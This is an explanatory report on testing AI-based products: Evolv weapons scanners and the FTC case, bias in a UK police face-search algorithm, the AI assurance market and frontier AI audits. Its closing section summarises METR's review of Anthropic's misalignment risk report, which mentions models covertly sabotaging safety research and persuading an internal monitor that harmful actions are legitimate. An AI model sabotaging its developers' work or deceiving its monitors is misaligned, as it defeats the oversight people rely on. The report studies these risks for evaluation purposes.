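In March 2024 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a trial of weapons scanners in the subway and demonstrated one of Evolv's. George had told investors that same month that subways were not a good use for the product.

The city could already draw on a seven-month trial of the scanners in 2022 at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx. Adams said hospitals had told him that the scanners were living up to expectations. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) published the trial's results after a public records request. About one visitor in four had set off an alarm. Law enforcement officers set off more than 7,000 of the alarms, presumably with their own guns. Of the other alarms, about one in 150 led to a weapon or another possible threat.

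The subway trial began on 26 July 2024 and ran for 30 days at 20 stations. The city did not pay for it. Adams called the early results "very impressive" in August, but the police published no results until October, when they released a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns.

| | Jacobi hospital, 2022 | Subway, 2024 |
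|---|---|---|
| Scans | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| All alarms | about 51,100 | 130 |
| False alarms | about 43,800 | 118 |
| False alarms as a share of scans | 23% | 4.3% |
| False alarms as a share of all alarms | 86% | 91% |
| Guns found, other than officers' | 24 | 0 |
| Knives found | 139 | 12 |
| Weapons missed | unknown | unknown |

The police reported the 4.3%. The 91% is the 118 false alarms divided by 130 total alarms, assuming that each of the 12 knives set off one alarm and that there were no other true alarms. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools such as pocket knives, which passengers may carry. If some were ordinary tools, even fewer of the alarms led to anything dangerous.

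Far fewer people set off false alarms in the subway than at the hospital, although passengers also carry plenty of metal. Donald Maye of IPVM told Sommerfeldt (*NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*) that the police had probably used a low sensitivity setting, which would also have made the scanners more likely to miss weapons. The police did not publish the setting.

Nobody knows whether any guns got through during the trial, although a hedge fund that had invested in Evolv called it a success because none had. Passengers could refuse the scan and enter by another turnstile, so anyone carrying a gun could easily avoid it. Even without that problem, the trial was too small to show much about gun detection. If one in 10,000 of the people scanned had carried a gun, a perfect scanner would still have had a 76% chance of finding none. To measure detection, the police would have had to send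 testers through with weapons, as NCS4 did in Columbus. The trial could at least show how many innocent passengers the scanners would stop, but the police did not say how many officers the trial required or how long each scan lasted.

### What the FTC did

The FTC filed a complaint against Evolv on 26 November 2024, together with a settlement that the company had already signed. All five commissioners voted to file the case. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceived customers by claiming that the scanner:

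- detects all weapons;
- ignores harmless personal items without requiring people to take them out;
- is faster and more accurate than a metal detector, with fewer false alarms;
- cuts labour costs by 70%.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises a separate charge about the NCS4 report, that Evolv had advertised the test as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and had sponsored the luncheons.

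A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December. Its terms, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bar Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless the claims are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says the case was about past marketing and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". This is a generous reading, since the FTC alleged, according to Ferguson, that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at higher settings up to 50% of its results were false positives.

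Some schools that had signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 also gained the right to cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. The FTC excluded any school or district that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The exclusions for pilots and later purchases make some sense, since those customers had seen the product work before committing more money. But districts that bought 15 or more scanners had no more reason than smaller buyers to doubt a misleading report.

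Evolv calculated that the right covered about 237 of its 5,323 scanners. Utica, whose experience the FTC cited against the company, probably could not use it because its board bought the scanners in March 2022, just before the period began. Charlotte first bought its scanners that month.

### How far enforcement can replace a check

The settlement came more than two years after the stabbing. A school that had signed a four-year contract in April 2022 had used two-thirds of it by the time it could cancel, and it got no refund for that period. Ferguson explains that the law the FTC used let it ask a court only to stop current or future violations, and that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had ended its practice of using that law to recover money. He thought even the right to cancel was at the edge of the FTC's powers. Holyoak thought it was beyond them and voted against that part of the settlement.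 Customers misled in the future may therefore get less.

Enforcement makes the seller's future statements more trustworthy, because Evolv would now violate a court order if it published a detection rate without good evidence. Other sellers may also be more careful, though it is hard to tell how much. But the settlement requires Evolv only to have the evidence, not to show it to customers. It also sets no minimum detection rate, so a scanner that misses four in ten large knives is still legal to sell if the seller describes it honestly.

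Many customers have stayed with Evolv. One school safety director told Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, that he had confiscated several guns on his first day with the scanners and hoped to buy more scanners. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract while the FTC was still investigating. By February 2026, Evolv said it was screening 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, was spending about $20 million on the scanners, but found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detector works. These schools may be right that the scanners are worth having, especially against guns, but growing sales are weak evidence of that, because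 sales also grew when Evolv was saying that the scanner found everything.

Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to test its products and talk to other users. A useful test could be simple. A district could ask the police to carry a handgun and a large knife through the scanner 30 times each while the building is empty, using the setting the school plans to use. It could then count false alarms at that setting over a week of normal mornings. A scanner that misses one knife in ten would have only about a 4% chance of catching the knife all 30 times. The district would still know little about other weapons, but it could write the setting and the miss and false-alarm rates into the contract, along with a right to end the contract if the scanner does not meet those rates.

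## The British police face-search algorithm

Evolv paid for the test that it showed to schools, whereas in Britain the buyer commissioned the test. The Home Office, the interior ministry, had bought a face-search algorithm for the police from the company Cognitec, and it asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. NPL found that it picked out the wrong people far more often in searches for some ethnic groups than for others. By the time police chiefs heard this, their forces had been using the version that NPL tested for about three years.

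### How a search works

The Police National Database pools records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales and from other bodies, such as Police Scotland and the National Crime Agency. It holds about 19 million searchable photographs that officers took of people they had detained. Police run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's results.

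An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell. The software compares this picture, called the probe image, with the custody photographs, called the gallery, and scores how similar the faces in each pair are. It lists the highest-scoring photographs as candidates, leaving out any that score below a threshold. A trained operator looks through the list. If the operator thinks one of the candidates is the right person, an investigating officer checks the match and should look for other evidence before acting on it.

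A search can go wrong in two ways. If the person in the picture is in the gallery, the software may leave the right photograph off the list. NPL measures this with the true positive identification rate, the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right photograph. If the person is not in the gallery, the software may still return a list of candidates, all of whom are the wrong person. NPL measures this with the false positive identification rate, the share of such searches that return at least one candidate.

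Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so police face the same kind of trade-off as a school choosing a sensitivity setting for its scanner. When a school scanner gives a false alarm, the guard can search the person's bag and apologise on the spot. But a false match in a face search harms someone police once detained, who may not know about the search until an officer calls.

### What the laboratory measured

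The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs that 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras had supplied. Some of the photographs imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots. NPL built a gallery from about 180,000 real custody photographs held by London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally between men and women from three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

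With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns a list of strangers. NPL therefore tested five thresholds, measuring how often searches found the right photograph and how often searches for absent people returned strangers.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
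|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The figures for Black people combine very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 0.1% for white women and zero for white men.

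Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This is correct at the 0.80 setting, but the ratio is very imprecise because the white women's rate is based on about one search. Still, NPL calculated that a difference as large as the one at 0.80 between white people and the other two groups would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. At 0.70 the ratio for Black and white women is only about five to one, although far more searches return false positives.

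The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell the two reporters which threshold police use. But the Home Office states that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In NPL's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differ widely.

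### Ten thousand searches

Suppose police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, and the people in the pictures have the same mix of sex and ethnic group as in the arrest figures NPL used. NPL's rates then give roughly these results:

| Person in the picture | Searches | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,919 | 0 | 581 |
| White women | 1,331 | 1 | 198 |
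| Black men | 858 | 3 | 230 |
| Asian men | 724 | 38 | 279 |
| Black women | 101 | 10 | 72 |
| Asian women | 68 | 2 | 32 |

At a threshold of 0.80, about 55 searches return somebody unconnected to the case. About 54 of those are for Asian or Black people, who appear in fewer than one in five of the pictures. The candidates mostly belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the harm falls mainly on Asian and Black people in the database. At 0.70, about 1,400 searches return an unconnected person, and searches for white men are the largest group because police search for them most. A search for a Black woman is still more than eight times as likely to return an unconnected person as a search for a white man. At 0.90, NPL's rates give no false positives.

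These numbers illustrate the algorithm's behaviour and are not estimates of what happened in real searches. The real gallery is about 100 times the size of NPL's, so each search has many more chances to match a stranger above the threshold. Its make-up also differs. If it resembles the arrest figures, it contains perhaps 190,000 photographs of Black women and 13 million of white men, whereas NPL used about 30,000 of each. White men would then have far more potential lookalikes in real use than in the test, so the real gap between the groups may well be narrower than the one NPL measured.

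Real pictures are also worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were mostly sharp and well lit, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectors found a "sizeable portion" of the country's recent custody photographs unusable for face matching. NPL warned that police might have to adjust the threshold for pictures of different quality.

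### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office added face search to the database in 2013 and upgraded the algorithm in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office's own tests in 2022 showed that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. The tests also showed more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey do not say how large these differences were. The Home Office thus had some evaluation capacity and an early warning before it commissioned NPL in winter 2023.

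Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Council wrote that the change had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and that a tactic that used to work was giving forces results "of limited benefit".

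At 25,000 searches a month, the fall means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. How much this matters depends on how many of those matches were correct. If real pictures scored as well as NPL's, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lose only about 8% of the correct matches. In that case, searches that returned a correct match would account for at most about 15 of the original 56 percentage points, and the other 41 would be searches that returned only strangers. Real pictures are poorer, however, so correct matches score lower and the higher threshold probably removed more than 8% of them.

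The police could have estimated how many of the lost leads were correct by taking a few hundred searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold and counting how many led to a confirmed identification. This would have required good records from investigating officers and very little knowledge of algorithms. The documents that the reporters describe give the number of leads lost but not the number of correct ones. They also don't show whether the Council considered a middle setting, such as 0.85. In NPL's test, that setting found 97.4% of the people who were in the gallery and gave false positives in only 0.2% of searches for people who weren't.

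Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told the reporters that the reversal made him ask whether the technology helps police only when they accept bias by race and sex. He added that wrong matches also waste police time. But searches also miss more true matches at a higher threshold. At 0.90, NPL's searches missed 17% of the Black men who were in the gallery and only 1% of the Asian men. NPL thinks a missed match does little harm to the person in the picture, but it may matter a great deal to a victim of the crime.

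### Whether human checks were enough

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and both an operator and an investigator have to look at it. After receiving NPL's results, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these checks. According to the Council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match.

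NPL placed the human checks outside the scope of its study. These checks surely remove many wrong candidates, but they do not necessarily make the remaining errors fairer. If operators reject nine out of ten wrong candidates in every group, the ratio of errors between the groups stays the same. The software also selects candidates for their resemblance to the person in the picture, so some wrong candidates will look convincing.

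The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and made too few other checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is therefore less reassuring, since forces with incomplete records could easily overlook a case.

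The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Some of these searches may have used other databases, but forces would be unlikely to get so many matches at the higher threshold, which had cut the share to 14%. Most forces were therefore probably still using a low threshold.

### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. This time NPL tested the algorithm before police used it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the department held an open competition and judged the bids partly on how the algorithms performed in its own test environment.

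NPL tested Idemia's algorithm on the same photographs as before. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the right photograph came first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group.

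This result is much better than Cognitec's, but it does not guarantee perfect searches in use. Even with no false positives in 3,914 searches, the true rate could be nearly one in a thousand, or higher if errors cluster on particular people. A gallery 100 times as large will also contain closer lookalikes, and blurred pictures will lower the scores of correct matches, so lookalikes may score as high as correct matches.

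The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, called the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That goes further than NPL, which found no bias only within a range of thresholds. At a threshold low enough to give an overall false positive rate of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences between ethnic groups at that threshold could have been due to chance, but those between age groups were statistically significant. At a very high threshold, the algorithm missed about 10% of Black women and 4% of white men.

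These other settings matter because police may use them. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on NPL's results and other evidence, and will monitor the service in use. But it also says the police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Forces could again complain of too few leads and ask for a lower threshold.

In December 2025 the Home Office was planning to test the new algorithm in police work early in 2026 and expected to bring it into use that year. In November 2026 it announced that forces can start to adopt the algorithm in 2027, but gave no results from a trial in police work. Meanwhile, police have presumably kept searching with the Cognitec version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates that version to 2020 and reports that Cognitec has updated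 its software several times since.

### What a state laboratory gives a buyer

NPL's testing for the Home Office was competent. It followed international standards for testing biometric systems and reported both kinds of error at several thresholds, whereas NCS4's public report on Evolv had combined unrelated scores into one number. NPL had already tested an NEC algorithm for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police under a contract from the end of 2021 (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the two forces knew from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the algorithm performed well, but they wanted to know how it performed in police work.

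The Metropolitan Police assembled the test data in 2022, including 180,000 custody photographs with each person's age, sex and ethnic group, which a commercial tester would have struggled to get. Other public bodies could then use the set at little extra cost and compare algorithms on the same pictures. NPL has now used it to test algorithms from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, and *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that it has also tested one from Corsight. Idemia supplied a program that let NPL run the searches itself. However, any weakness in the set affects every test. All four rely on the same 401 volunteers, whose pictures are clearer than most of those from a crime scene.

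NPL had no stake in selling any of these products, but it was not independent of the buyer. A Home Office minister told Parliament that the ministry had commissioned the report "as the provider of the system", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, nearly 15 months after police chiefs had learned of them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the ministry and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO lacked the results because the buyer had kept them private, much as Evolv had kept the full results for its scanners from buyers.

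The test also came later than it needed to. The Home Office paid for the NEC study in 2021, the year it upgraded the Cognitec algorithm, and the photographs were ready in 2022. If it had tested Cognitec's algorithm before the upgrade, it could have compared rival products or set a higher threshold from the start. By 2024, officers were used to finding a possible match in more than half of their searches and saw any correction as a loss. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

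A laboratory also can't make a buyer act on its results. NPL measured the effect of the threshold, but the police chose which threshold to use. Some forces do act on a warning. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans people passing a camera, after the force identified possible problems with accuracy and bias.

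The government now plans a law that would require independent tests for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The law would give test results more weight, but the government has yet to settle important details. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks who will decide whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable. If the police keep that decision, they could receive accurate test results and still choose the setting that produces more leads and more bias, as they did in 2024.

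## The market for independent AI testing

The Home Office could turn to a national laboratory, but a city or a small ministry usually has to hire a tester. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that more than 524 companies sell AI assurance in Britain, and that they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Assurance means the evidence that a system is trustworthy for a given use, the judgement drawn from that evidence, and the services that supply the evidence. The roadmap describes the quality of these services as "currently unclear".

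A buyer that wants an independent test has far fewer than 524 companies to choose from. AI developers and the organisations that use AI can produce assurance themselves, and the roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. It puts the number of assurance firms based in Britain at 161.

### What a buyer can hire

In a technical audit, the auditor runs the system on test data and measures how often it is right, or compares its error rates for different groups. In a governance audit, the auditor mostly reads documents and interviews staff to learn how a company manages risk. A governance auditor at a company that sells transcription software might find careful records and a prompt complaints procedure, but miss that the software garbles speech in regional accents. A buyer worried about accents has to ask for a technical audit and specify whose speech the auditor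 should use.

The British Standards Institution sells a technical testing service. It examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets, and follows an international standard for measuring bias, so another tester could in principle repeat the work.

A tester may need the seller's training data, the model itself, the system's outputs, a record of updates and repairs, and documents on how the company is run. Testers told the British government that they often struggle to get these. Some companies want to protect commercial secrets, some are in a hurry to sell, and some don't see the risk. Hiring an expert is therefore not enough when a seller calls its accuracy figures "proprietary." The buyer would do better to write the tester's access into its contract with the seller before paying for any testing. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where a tester can examine a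 system without taking away its contents, may help with secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted one with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

Even with full access, the tester may do a poor job, and a buyer that can't judge an AI system often can't judge a test of one either, which makes testing a credence good too. The roadmap gives several reasons for concern. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what a tester should measure a system against. Certificates of skill in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

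### Three ways to vouch for a tester

The government considered three ways to help customers recognise a good tester.

| Model | What gets the mark | What a buyer could learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | The person has shown certain skills and can lose the title for misconduct | Nobody has settled which skills a tester needs |
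| Certification of processes | A method, such as a bias audit | The tester follows a recognised method | It is slow and costly, and the best methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | An organisation | An authorised body found it competent and impartial for specified work | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to begin by certifying people. It judged the market too young for the other two models, and pointed to cybersecurity, where certification under one international scheme took an average of six months to a year and many companies dropped out because of the cost. It also feared that certifying methods now would wrongly suggest that experts agree on them. These are good reasons, but a professional title is weak evidence about a particular test, because a well-qualified tester who gets only the seller's data and three days to work will probably miss a great deal.

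All three models provide assurance about the tester, not the AI system, because the government left certification of AI products out of its plan. A buyer with an accredited tester therefore still has to read the tester's findings.

Buyers also need to check what an accreditation covers. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In September 2025 it reported that seven certifiers were close to accreditation and another 12 were working towards it. UKAS checks that the certifier is competent, and the certifier checks that the company has a proper system for managing its AI. Neither has to measure how often a particular product is wrong. These certificates may help a buyer rule out careless companies, but they don't show that a product suits the buyer's purpose.

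### What Britain had done by late 2026

The roadmap promised a consortium to build a profession of AI assurance, a skills framework, a map of the information testers need, and an £11 million fund for new testing methods. *One year on*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK for a meeting in September 2026, reported that the consortium had been set up, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. Work on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and the information map was "underway". The National Physical Laboratory was leading a new Centre for AI Measurement, which aims to provide common measures so that customers can compare testers' claims.

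The sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. The government had planned to open its fund to applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens". The lack of a framework and professional body is not surprising after only a year, but it meant that a buyer hiring a tester in late 2026 could not rely on a professional title any more than it could a year earlier.

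### When the seller pays the tester

A seller usually pays for tests of its own product, because it needs the results to win customers. The tester then has a reason to please the seller, who can hire a different tester next time. NCS4 had this incentive when Evolv paid it to test Evolv's scanner.

A seller can also gain an advantage even when the testers are honest. Suppose each tester passes all safe systems but mistakenly passes 20% of unsafe ones. A seller with an unsafe system hires five testers and shows customers only a favourable report. If the testers' mistakes are independent, the seller has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 systems were unsafe, the chance that a system with a pass is unsafe rises from 5% to 14% if every seller of an unsafe system does this. A buyer can protect itself by asking the seller for a signed list of every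 outside test it has commissioned, including any it stopped early.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditors and the companies they audit would have to wait before starting work on the other side. The paper also proposes other ways to pay auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they judge.

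A buyer that pays for a test also has a conflict of interest if it has already announced the purchase or started using the system, as the Home Office had with its face-search algorithm. But a buyer that has not yet committed usually wants to know about faults, so the best time for it to pay for a test is before it signs the contract.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from environmental regulation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

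The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. For two years, 240 plants carried on as before while the other 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a good report or punish a bad one.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
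- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but the repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. The audits were therefore almost useless for telling which plants complied. Out of every 100 plants, the auditors passed 93. Even if all 7 that they failed were really over the limit, 52 of those 93 were too, so a pass lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit only from 59% to 56%.

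Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were also more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

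### What could carry over to AI

A large public buyer could also assign testers at random. The General Services Administration, for example, could keep a list of qualified testers and draw one by lot for each product a company wants to sell to federal agencies. A single city buys too little AI to do this, though several cities could share a list. Each draw would have to be limited to testers with the right skills, since an expert on face recognition may know little about chatbots. In a field with only two or three competent testers, a draw would make less difference.

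Central payment would work in much the same way. Each seller would pay a fixed fee into a common pool, which would pay the tester whatever the result. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks outside evaluation should eventually be funded by governments or by a fund with several contributors. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Anthropic also says that an independent evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, though the team doing the work may depend on it.

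Repeated checks are the easiest part to copy because they require no power over the seller. A buyer could hire a second tester to repeat a tenth of the first one's measurements. It could also slip in cases whose answers it already knows. A benefits office, for example, might include 30 old claims on which the AI system made serious mistakes. If the tester reports only 12 of the mistakes, the office has evidence that the tester is unreliable, even if it doesn't understand the tester's methods.

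But pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI system. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and two competent teams with the right instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a disagreement was good evidence that somebody had done the job badly or lied. Two honest AI testers can disagree because they chose different questions, or because the seller updated the model between their tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, and that companies do not make standard claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, it is premature to talk of "auditing" such companies, because an auditor needs something definite to check. Her argument applies much less to face-search algorithms, because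 testers have agreed on how to count their errors.

The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants that broke the limit, so an honest reading gave a dirty plant a reason to clean up. A seller of AI has a similar reason only if customers turn down systems that fail.

### How deeply an auditor has looked

Brundage and colleagues want buyers to be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. They focus on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would check the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside can buy it.

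Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in what the auditor can see, how long the audit lasts, and how much the auditor must take on trust.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described it as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. A buyer could infer that outsiders had checked specific claims about the system and found them consistent with what the company showed them, but could infer little about anything the company chose not to show.

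**AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so the findings depend less on the company's statements. The audit also covers risks across the company, which takes more work. A buyer could have some confidence in the company's general practices, such as how it protects customers' data and decides whether to release a model. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

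At AAL-3, the auditor assumes much less and examines all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. A buyer could infer that the audit would probably have found an important problem even if the company had not pointed it out.

**AAL-4** replaces the one-off audit with continuous verification. The auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. A buyer could then rely on the findings even if it distrusted the seller.

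Technical and organisational obstacles prevented anyone from carrying out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit when Brundage and colleagues wrote. A buyer has reason to doubt a company that advertises one without explaining what has changed. The levels describe the audit, not its result. An AAL-2 audit may conclude that a system is dangerous, so a company could mislead customers by advertising only the level.

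The duration matters because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those change. For a buyer, this means asking which version of the system the auditor examined and whether the seller has changed it since.

Brundage and colleagues urge governments to require frontier audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from the extra demand, though that does not make the proposal wrong. A more practical limit is that a frontier audit covers the developer of the underlying model. A ministry that buys a benefits chatbot built on that model would learn that the developer guards against theft and misuse, but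 would still have to find out whether the chatbot gives claimants correct answers. The proposal mostly leaves out specialised systems such as weapons scanners and face-search programs.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders have begun to review the claims of frontier AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its models. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by secretly sabotaging the work they give it.

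METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". When METR reviewed an earlier report, Anthropic also gave it other material (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the October review or block it altogether, but removed nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after showing Anthropic the text, though it clarified some wording and improved the method of an experiment.

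METR agreed that the risk was low. But according to 春夏冬, it thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. This matters to a buyer because an assurance based on limited capability weakens with every improvement, while good safeguards may keep the risk low in the next model too. A ministry whose supplier replaces the model next spring can't apply METR's conclusion to the new one.

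METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had measured whether its models could carry out harmful tasks covertly, and used the results to judge whether the models could evade the system that monitors their use inside the company. METR found this a poor substitute for testing the monitoring system itself. For example, the measure left out attempts to convince a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, a tactic that later appeared in real incidents. Anthropic had also argued that its models were unlikely to have a serious, undiscovered tendency to misbehave in particular circumstances. METR pointed to an incident that seemed to reveal such a tendency, which cast doubt on the whole argument.

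The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples of worrying behaviour by its models and of how the monitoring system had responded. METR saw these examples and concluded from them that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the missing items, have people attack the monitoring system from end to end to find its gaps, and consider how AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

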